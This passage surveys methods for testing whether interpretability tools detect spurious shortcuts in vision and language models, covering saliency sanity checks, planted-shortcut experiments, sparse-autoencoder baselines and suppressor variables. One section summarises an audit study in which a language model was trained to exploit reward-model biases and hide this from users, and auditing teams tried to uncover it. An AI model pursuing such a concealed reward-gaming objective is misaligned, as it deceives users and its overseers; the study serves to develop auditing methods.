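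BEE can find only shortcuts that appear in its list of phrases. For images, the shortcuts must first appear in a captioning model's output, which will include firemen but is unlikely to include compression traces or the brightness of a particular scanner. The filter in step 2 also removes phrases classified as part of a class before anyone sees the ranking, but someone who knows the field should make that judgement.

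Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, search for shortcuts without a list of phrases. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, on vision transformers. An autoencoder reproduces the activity at one place in the network. A transcoder takes the activity that enters a block of computation and predicts what comes out:

zˡ = φ(Wˡ xˡ), ŷˡ = Σ over layers l′ ≤ l of Dˡ′→ˡ zˡ′

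Here xˡ is the input to the block in layer l, zˡ is a sparse list of features, and φ is the function that keeps it sparse. The prediction ŷˡ combines features from that layer and all earlier ones. The matrices W and D stay fixed after training, so multiplying them gives the connection strength from one feature to a later one without running the network on any image. Chen and colleagues call the resulting graph a global concept circuit.

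Large weights can connect features that are never active together. Multiplying each weight by how often its two features are active at the same time corrects for this. In a test of these adjusted weights, ablating the ten features with the strongest connections for each of 50 ImageNet classes lowered CLIP's accuracy on those classes from 60% to 22%. Ablating features chosen by raw weight lowered it only to 48%, and ablating random features did not lower it.

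One way to look for shortcuts is to start with the feature that most influences the score for a class, then compare the raw weight of each of its connections with how often the two connected features appear together in images of that class. A connected feature is labeled spurious if its weight is high but it rarely appears with the class. This method picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", which both match shortcuts that earlier researchers had found by other means. A person still has to look at the images that activate a feature to learn what it is.

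The rule reverses the usual worry, which is about features that appear with a class too often. It makes sense if the model gives a lot of weight to something that is usually absent. But a hospital tag that appears in images of 95% of sick patients would have both a high weight and a high frequency, so Chen and colleagues would label it "causal". They combine images from three collections to make this mistake less likely, but that helps only if the shortcut is rarer in some of them. They give just two classes as examples and do not measure how many known shortcuts the rule would miss.

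They also used transcoder features to correct a classifier on Waterbirds. They identified the features that mattered for birds on land backgrounds and for birds on water backgrounds, kept those common to both, and ablated the rest by setting each to its average value. Accuracy on waterbirds against land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds against land fell from 98% to 95%. Ablating the same number of random active features instead lowered accuracy on waterbirds against land to 22%. Ordinary sparse autoencoders, used the same way, raised it from 48% to only 53%. This suggests that transcoders are better for removing a known shortcut, but the researchers had already sorted the images by background, so the result is little evidence that the method can find an unknown one.

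### An audit for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to a test of discovery in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a language model to have an objective its users would not want, then asked teams who did not know the objective to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. A reward model can have biases, and a language model may learn to satisfy them at the user's expense. The researchers invented a set of these biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases and to conceal this. The finished model also exploited biases that the documents had described but that training had never rewarded.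 This suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, rather than just a list of habits.

Four teams had three days to investigate the model. The three teams with access to its internal activity and training data found the hidden objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoder features, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

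Feature inspection suits this kind of search because it connects odd behaviour to a possible reason. If a feature is active while the model adds chocolate to a recipe, an auditor can look up the text that activates the feature most. That text may describe the biases of reward models. The teams did not know in advance what they were looking for, so their results avoid the main weakness of SHIFT as evidence.

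The result still does not show how much the features contributed, because the successful teams had access to both the model's activity and its training data, while the unsuccessful team had neither. The training data contained documents that openly described the biases, so an auditor could find the biases by searching the text. A fair test of feature inspection would need a team with access to the model's activity but not its training data. Most outsiders who audit a model with downloadable weights have this kind of access.

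## Testing whether the inspection method would find a known fault

Anthropic could judge its auditing teams because it had built the fault they were looking for. Anyone can test an inspection method the same way, by trying it on a model with a known fault. The first step is an easier test of whether the method's explanations depend on the model at all.

### Explaining a network with random weights

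In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran two such tests on heat maps. In the first, they replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing it had learned remained. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it could only guess on new images. In both tests, a map that reflects what a network has learned should change greatly.

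Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but discards negative values as it passes back through the network, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map. Guided Backprop's maps, which people had liked for their crispness, also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using any network.

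After several layers had been randomised, a person could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients map, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture remains visible in the map even when the weights are random. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 1 and 0.8, the baseline is black, and a linear model gives them weights of 2, −1, 3 and −2. Their attributions are 0, 0, 3 and −1.6. With random weights of −1, 4, −2 and 1.5, the attributions are 0, 0, −2 and 1.2. If the display ignores signs, the last two pixels stand out in both maps.

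A method that fails these tests is little help in finding shortcuts, because its maps would look alike whether or not the network relied on a hospital tag. Passing is much weaker evidence about a method's usefulness, because a program that scattered dots over the image in a pattern computed from the weights would pass both tests.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result also depends on the images and the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A random network may respond to the digit simply because it is there, and a trained network should respond to it too, so similar maps do not prove that the method ignores the model. In causal terms, the task affects both the trained network and the images used for the test, which confounds the comparison. They propose averaging over several tasks:

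effect of the model on image x = Σₜ P(t | x) × [ S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ]

Here S is the map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that image x came from task t.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which the right map for a trained network would differ from a random network's. In one, each picture showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The random network's maps highlighted both objects, while the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, with both Guided Backprop and plain gradients. Guided Backprop therefore depends on the model, at least on some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that comparing maps from trained and random networks may be too weak a test to show which method is better. They suggest comparing methods on specially built tasks where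 the right answer is known, and a task with a planted shortcut is one example.

### The tag, the stripe and the blur

The most thorough planted-shortcut experiment is the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues that supplied the definition of a spurious feature used above. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, grade knee X-rays for arthritis, and identify ten dog breeds in photographs. They planted one of three signals in each training set: a small text tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The signal always went with one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

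A network trained on such data may not use the signal, so the researchers measured reliance as in the first section. They added the signal to images and calculated the share that switched to the signal's class, which they call the spurious score. They counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal only if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class. They excluded networks in between, so we can learn little from the results about partial reliance, which may be more common in practice.

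The researchers then compared heat maps in three ways.

- **Known signal found.** This is the similarity between a faulty network's map of an image with the signal and an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High is good.
- **Cause for concern.** This is the similarity between the faulty and the normal network's maps of an image without the signal. If it is high, someone who looks only at such images has no reason to become suspicious.
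- **False alarm.** This is the similarity between the two networks' maps of an image with the signal. High is bad, because the normal network looks faulty. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal one.

Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with SSIM, a standard score for how alike two images look. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the average scores for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many noisy copies of the image.

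| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal found | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal found | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
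| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it and the image contained it. The stripes gave similar results. None of the methods highlighted the blurred background, even though the researchers knew where it was and the networks relied on it just as heavily.

The methods also highlighted tags that the network ignored. On the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the ideal tag map slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). The other methods' maps matched it better for the faulty network, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. A bright tag in such a map was therefore almost no evidence of whether the network used the tag. Guided Backprop had the best score for finding the known tag and also the worst false alarm scores, as expected of a method that traces whatever stands out in the picture.

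The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. All but Guided Backprop's are low, which seems to mean that the maps of untagged images could reveal the faulty network. But an inspector normally has no sound version of the model to compare it with, and two sound networks with different random starting weights may also produce different maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal. Their user study supports this conclusion more directly than the similarity scores do.

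The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. When the user tested for each fault, TCAV identified the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist had also marked six anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores for these concepts did not differ detectably between faulty and normal networks, so a user who tested only sensible concepts would have missed the fault. An automatic variant of TCAV, which cuts images into segments and treats those as concepts, isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested.

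The remaining kind of explanation ranks the training images by how much each influenced the network's error on a given test image. For a tagged test image, the top of a faulty network's list contained more tagged images than a normal network's did. A common score for such lists is the share of top images from the same class as the test image. This score was higher for the faulty networks because all the tagged training images belonged to one class, which made the fault look like an improvement.

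### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Of these, 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. The team warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. The table gives the median answers.

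| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led people to reject the faulty model unless they had been warned. Even then, only people who saw TCAV scores rejected it, probably because TCAV charts the suspected signal by name.

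The explanations did have some effect. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or TCAV scores gave the faulty model a 3 and the normal one a 4, whereas people who saw no explanation gave both a 4. The paper reports the lower ratings of the faulty model as statistically significant. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and a reviewer who is unsure will often approve a model. Showing people the influential training images lowered their rating of the normal model by the same amount.

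### Why earlier success stories looked better

These results seem to contradict the earlier cases in which heat maps showed models relying on snow behind wolves or a source tag in horse photos. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the difference to what the user knew beforehand. In most of the earlier studies, the researchers already knew or suspected what the spurious signal was, so they could choose the right images and recognise what they saw.

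A heat map can expose a shortcut only if the reviewer looks at an image that contains the shortcut and asks for the map of the class that the shortcut predicts. The shortcut must also be something a person can see and name. The wolf experiment met all these conditions.

The first condition fails easily when the shortcut is rare. A fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC had the source tag, so a reviewer who looked at ten at random would have had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing it at least once. If only 1% of the photographs had the tag, the chance would be 10%. Clustering the maps with SpRAy reduces this problem.

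The published cases are also a selected sample, because a team that finds a tag has something to publish, while a team whose maps missed one usually doesn't know it. Published successes therefore can't show how often the maps miss a tag. Testers can measure how often a method misses shortcuts by planting some themselves, because they then know how many there are to find.

### Two replies to the pessimistic result

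Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise the similarity measures. They made artificial explanations for networks that sorted simple shapes, with a stripe as the planted signal. An ideal heat map scored 1.000 for finding the signal, and a noise map scored 0.965, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had found that two images of random noise have a similarity close to zero. The measure evidently depends on details such as how the maps are scaled and how much of each is empty, so a score of 0.65 means little without the score of a noise map in the same set-up. This also weakens the evidence for false alarms, because two mostly dark maps may count as similar whether or not both highlight the tag.

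Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity score with the accuracy of a second classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks. The classifier learned to tell faulty networks from sound ones using the explanations of 140 of them, and the researchers tested it on the other 60. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and the noise maps gave 0.51. The ideal heat maps gave only 0.82, because a faulty network behaves normally on some images.

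The classifier did well with real explanations. For integrated gradients, its accuracy was 0.80 when the signal was a small square, 0.83 for a stripe and 0.72 for faint noise over the whole image. Its accuracy was 0.84 to 0.90 on images that belonged to the signal's class but did not contain the signal, where a human reviewer has the least evidence. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that heat maps often contain much information about shortcuts that people cannot see.

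That may be right, but the classifier had a large advantage. It was trained on explanations from many networks, each labelled as faulty or sound, for the same signal it had to detect. Nobody has such examples for an unknown shortcut. The classifier may also have learned something other than the shortcut. On images that neither contained the stripe nor belonged to its class, the ideal maps gave no information about whether a network was faulty, yet the classifier still reached 0.69 with the real maps. Some general difference between the faulty and sound networks must have helped.

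Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested other methods in *Right for the Wrong Reason* and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and planted one of three signals in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. The signals imitated real artefacts: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanting dark area across the bottom of the image. The test images had the same signals in the same proportions, so the AUC rose to almost 1 as the proportion increased.

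The main measure was the share of the signal's pixels that ranked in the top 10% by attribution, so a random map would score about 0.1. The test used only images on which adding or removing the signal changed the diagnosis. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines. The version tested divides the image into patches, which can cover a small tag completely but do not fit long thin lines. Attri-Net, a network that computes a map for each disease and bases its prediction on that map, gave the most balanced results and was the only method to show the lines recognisably. Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop did poorly. Guided Backprop gave the signals about the same prominence whether or not the training images had contained them.

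Selecting images in this way makes the comparison with a network trained without tags less clear. If adding a tag changes that network's diagnosis, the tag did affect the output, and a map that highlights it is not entirely wrong.

Sun and colleagues knew where each signal was and could show it in every test image they scored. Their result therefore agrees with the finding that attributions can reveal a visible signal to someone who knows about it. It also shows that the choice of method matters a great deal, and that a method can work for one shape of artefact and fail for another. They did not test whether people would notice the signals, which they name as the next step.

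### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Planted shortcuts can also test sparse autoencoders, as in the removal of gender from the biography classifier. But people also use autoencoders to find features nobody has thought of, and no one has a complete list of a real network's true features to check the results against. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore began *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial data whose features they knew.

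They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each data point from about 20 of them. Some features were thousands of times more common than others, as seems to happen in real networks. They then trained four designs of autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the data, which usually counts as fairly good reconstruction. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

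Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones. This is a problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, because a tag that appears on 1% of X-rays would be a rare feature. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance.

For real networks, they asked whether trained autoencoders do better than partly random ones. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the directions that the features stand for. They built three baselines:

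- a frozen decoder, in which the directions stay random and only the encoder learns
- a frozen encoder, in which the weights that determine when a feature responds stay random
- a soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction may move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point

They trained these, with 73,728 features each, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each of 200 features from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the feature. The predictions had an accuracy of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The table gives other measures for the BatchTopK design. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, and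 editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

High interpretability scores are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses. When there are tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, which also inflates the probing scores.

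However, the comparison is less damaging than it looks from the closest scores alone. No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure, since the best baseline score for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the best for editing from the soft-frozen one. The soft-frozen decoder is also far from random, because its constraint leaves room for a lot of learning. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a meaningful feature (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), whereas two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the feature responses were random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

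Fully trained autoencoders were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across two models and several layers. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, on the same data and with several random starts, and reporting the gap on each measure separately.

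Someone who uses an autoencoder to look for shortcuts can do the same. In the biography experiment, for example, they could remove the gender features again using an autoencoder with a frozen decoder, to see how much of the gain in worst-group accuracy depends on learned directions.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond. The analysis had tested many small volumes of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests.

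*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a more serious form. Its simplest demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. Across 300 film-review sentences, several of the model's activity patterns correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. The paper cites similar results for most of the methods discussed above. For example, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and still obtained features that looked interpretable.

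If an inspector tests 73,728 features for a link with the diagnosis and none has one, about 3,700 will still pass at p < 0.05. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests brings the expected number of false correlations below one. This correction does not help with the probe, because its accuracy really is better than chance. A network with random weights scrambles its input but preserves much of the information in it, including which words occurred. The right baseline for the probe is therefore its accuracy on random networks rather than the accuracy of guessing.

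The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with an error margin and a stated alternative that it has to beat. A simple version is to run the whole analysis on B networks of the same design with random weights and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The comparison with random networks requires no new training. Other comparisons randomise only one block of the network or shuffle the labels, depending on which alternative the inspector wants to exclude.

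An explanation that beats a random-network baseline may not be the only one that fits. A network may contain several mechanisms that can each produce the same output. Removing one may change nothing because another takes over, and two inspectors may report different mechanisms, both with good evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well and using more targeted interventions to narrow them down.

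The paper argues against relying on better methods instead of statistics, because many of the improvements so far, such as limits on the complexity of probes, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. It does not apply its stricter standard to exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. An inspector hunting for shortcuts should therefore feel free to write down any feature that looks odd, but the standard applies once someone claims that the model relies on that feature.

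### A protocol for testing a tool before using it

Put together, these experiments suggest how to test an inspection tool on the kind of fault that someone actually fears.

1. **Plant a shortcut that resembles the feared one.** If the worry is a scanner that makes images slightly brighter, plant a slight change in brightness. Success with a text tag says little about brightness, as the results for the blur show. Match the expected frequency too, because rare signals are harder to find.
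2. **Train several models with the shortcut and several without it.** Compute the spurious score of each to confirm which ones rely on the shortcut. Include some models with intermediate scores, which the 2022 experiment left out. If the real model is too large to train repeatedly, fine-tune copies of it on contaminated data.
3. **Run the tool on random versions of the network as well.** For a sparse autoencoder, add the frozen baselines. Drop any tool whose output looks equally convincing on these.
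4. **Give the models to an inspector who does not know the answer.** The inspector should be someone who would do the real check, and should not know what the shortcut is or how many models have one. Supply ordinary images in their natural proportions, without picking out those that contain the shortcut.
5. **Have the inspector write down each suspicion before seeing the answer.** A faulty model counts as found only if the inspector names the planted feature. If the inspector suspects something else, change that feature and see whether the output changes before counting a false alarm, because the model may have picked up a real shortcut that nobody planted.
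6. **Repeat the inspection with a second person who knows what to look for.** If only this person succeeds, the tool can confirm a suspicion but is unlikely to raise one. If both fail, the tool does not show this kind of fault at all.

A test of an inspection method should record misses and false alarms separately, because an inspector who rejects every model has no misses. If an inspector flags models at random, the miss rate and false alarm rate add up to about 1, and a useful tool has to bring that sum well below 1.

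Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If an inspector finds the shortcut in all of 10 faulty models, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If the inspector finds it in all of 30, the limit falls to about 10%. These limits hold only for shortcuts like the planted one, so a team worried that its model uses tags or brightness as a shortcut needs a separate trial for each.

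## Judging which features are implausible

A tool that passes these trials produces a list of features, and a person must then decide which of them the model should not use. That person may reject a feature that a good model needs or approve one that only looks sensible. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) warn in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that human judgement is prone to both errors and is therefore not enough to validate an explanation.

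### Features that remove noise

Suppose a model has to estimate a quantity s from two inputs,

x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n

where n is noise unrelated to s, and both s and n have mean 0 and variance 1. The best model computes x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly. An expert would correctly say that x₂ carries no information about s, since their correlation is zero. Yet the model gives x₂ as much weight as x₁, with the opposite sign. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

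The cost of losing x₂ depends on how someone removes it.

| Treatment of x₂ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| left in place | 0 |
| dropped, and the model refitted | 0.5 |
| set to zero in the existing model | 1 |
| shuffled between cases | 2 |

The refitted model can do no better than x₁/2, which misses s by (s − n)/2, and the variance of that error is 0.5.

Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so the model has to correct for age. If the normal value were 100 plus half the patient's age, a reading of 140 would be 5 too high at age 70 and 25 too high at age 30. The model would therefore give age a negative weight, and a reviewer would see that being older lowers the predicted risk. This looks like the asthma term in the pneumonia model, which was dangerous. But age by itself does not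 predict the disease, whereas asthma by itself did predict survival in the pneumonia data.

The same ambiguity affects protected attributes such as sex. A hiring model that puts weight on sex may be using it to predict performance, or to correct a test score for a difference between men and women that has nothing to do with the job. Similarly, the diffraction network that relied on background texture may have been subtracting the background from the signal. Checking whether the background alone predicts the crystal proportions would help show whether it was doing so.

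*Feature salience* (2026) extends the point to watermarks, which a model may subtract from the pixels they cover. Such a model does not necessarily get worse on images without the watermark. In the example above, the output is still s if the noise disappears from both inputs. But a suppressor can still cause errors at a new hospital. If that hospital has the same noise in x₁ but does not record x₂, the error rises to 1.

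Most popular attribution methods give suppressors a nonzero score. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives this mathematically for a range of methods, using a slightly more general version of the two-input example. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical dependence on the label. That seems too strict for someone checking a model, because the model does rely on x₂ and a score that reflects this is faithful. But it would be wrong to conclude from the score that the model treats x₂ as evidence about s.

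One remedy is to compute how each input varies with the model's output,

patternⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, output)

which gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea to non-linear models by first fitting a simple linear model around one input, as LIME does, and then converting its weights. This reduced false attributions on a benchmark of artificial images.

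The covariance has the opposite weakness, because it is also nonzero for a feature that the model does not use but that correlates with one it does. A reviewer therefore needs to check both whether the model relies on the feature and whether the feature predicts the label.

| Changing it alone changes the output | It predicts the label by itself | Likely role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | evidence, sound or spurious | the tag in the X-ray classifier |
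| yes | no | suppressor, or half of a combination | age in the blood pressure model |
| no | yes | correlate of something the model uses | the tag, if the classifier reads only the sign of disease |

The second row includes "combination" because some features are predictive only alongside others. If one ward tags its sick patients and another tags its healthy ones, the tag alone doesn't predict the diagnosis, but the tag and the ward together reveal it. A reviewer who dismissed the tag as a suppressor would miss a shortcut.

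### Patterns that people cannot see

Some features look meaningless because people cannot perceive them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues studied such features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people see no difference but a model changes its answer. They altered each photograph in a training set until an ordinary classifier output a randomly chosen label, then gave the photograph that label. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog until the classifier output "cat", and labelled it "cat", so the pictures looked mislabelled to people. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

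The new network correctly classified 63.3% of the test photographs in CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing among the ten classes. On a restricted version of ImageNet it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training. In a harsher variant, all training images from a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on restricted ImageNet. The faint alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict their labels.

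Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them instead to networks storing many concepts as overlapping directions. People may also be able to see some of the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a computer would give to most of the adversarial images they saw.

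A feature that generalises but means nothing to people may not be a fault. Ilyas and colleagues think its use should at least be unsurprising, since a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. Bell and Wang criticise the demand that models use the same features as humans. This demand presupposes a complete account of human vision, and some findings about perception differ substantially between societies. In medicine, rejecting every unfamiliar pattern would mean rejecting any sign of disease that doctors have not yet discovered.

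Relying on such a pattern is arguably a fault, because nobody can foresee when it will stop working, and a doctor who cannot see the pattern cannot notice that it has misled the model. Saying that the pattern generalises is also a weaker claim than it sounds. Ilyas and colleagues tested on photographs from the same collections as the training images, and the compression traces in the bird photographs would have passed such a test too. Bell and Wang point out that researchers who want correlations to generalise rarely specify to which data, and that no correlation holds in all possible data.

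A sensible compromise is to test an unfamiliar pattern on data that vary in the ways the model's inputs will vary in use, such as data from other scanners and hospitals or in other file formats. If the pattern still predicts well, its strangeness alone is a poor reason to reject it, unless someone might tamper with the inputs.

Familiar features can also be hard to judge, because their relevance depends on how the task is defined. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph, labelled "tench", of a person holding a fish. The person counts as irrelevant background only because the list of classes includes "tench" but not "angler".

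### Sensible features that stand in for something else

A reviewer is more likely to approve a feature that is relevant to the subject. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) examined intensive-care records used to predict death, which included whether a patient received norepinephrine or a ventilator. Like chest drains, these features record what doctors decided, and their meaning changes if a hospital treats earlier or later. They still look like reasonable predictors because the sickest patients need these treatments.

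Drenkow and colleagues also studied a model's task of recognising stigmatising language about patients in medical notes. For two of three tasks, the label was more closely associated with the clinical specialty than with the patient's race or sex. In this hospital system, all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that recognises the specialty has learned a good deal about the patient's sex or race. A reviewer might miss this and approve of the model's use of specialty because writing habits differ between departments.

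### Labels that do not fit their features

Features from a sparse autoencoder add another source of error, because the reviewer judges them partly by a label that another person or, more often, a language model has written. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to check 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. Three other language models had written explanations of each feature, and automatic tests had scored the explanations. Each researcher assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended these decisions to the rest.

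By this count, only 45% to 51% of the features had explanations that fitted. Another 43% to 46% were active on texts with no discernible pattern in common. These percentages are rough because the classifier did badly. Kim and colleagues compared the researchers' hand labels and the classifier's extensions with the decisions of one author, who had spent longer on 233 of the features with help from the language model Claude Opus 4.8. The hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the extensions 0.23 to 0.29 on macro-F1, which balances misses against false alarms in each category and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

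A baseline that used only the automatic scores reached 0.36. It classified 58% of the features without a coherent pattern as well explained. An inspector who trusts such scores may therefore accept a feature that has no single meaning because its label looks sensible.

Combining all three researchers' judgments raised the score to 0.62, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for each person's complete session. Most of the gain came from replacing the classifier's decisions with a researcher's hand labels, so this is weaker evidence for group decisions than it seems. Majority voting changed 21 labels for a net gain of only nine, though it could apply to just 33 features.

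Even a label that fits the data well can be wrong about what the feature responds to. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched features to attributes that people had marked in photographs of birds, such as a spotted breast. They then used an image generator to change one attribute while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same, and computed

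score = Δ(attribute added) − Δ(attribute removed)

where Δ is the average change in whether the matched features are active. If the features always switched on when the attribute appeared and off when it disappeared, the score would be 1 − (−1) = 2. For untrained autoencoders it was near zero.

With the TopK design, larger dictionaries gave better matches up to 2,048 features, but the response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. In photographs of everyday scenes, the quality of the match was a poor predictor of the response. A feature labelled "spotted breast" may therefore respond to something that merely accompanies spotted breasts, such as a type of background. This is the worst kind of labelling error when looking for shortcuts, because the false label names the property that the reviewer hopes to find.

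### Who should judge, and from what evidence

The order in which a reviewer sees the evidence seems to matter. One of the three researchers in the *DECODE* study read the generated explanations before looking at the texts that activated a feature, and later had to reverse three decisions. The other two looked at the texts first and didn't have this problem. Three people are too few to settle the question, but looking at the texts first takes no extra work. Another researcher found surface patterns easier to overlook than patterns of meaning, which is worrying because message headers and formatting are typical shortcuts.

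The most useful examples are those in which the feature is active but the label differs from the one it predicts. In the X-ray example, 95% of tagged patients are sick. A reviewer who looks at ten random tagged X-rays has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing only sick patients, and could conclude that the feature responds to disease. About 25 in every 1,000 X-rays show a tag and healthy lungs, and from these the reviewer can tell whether the tag or the disease activates the feature.

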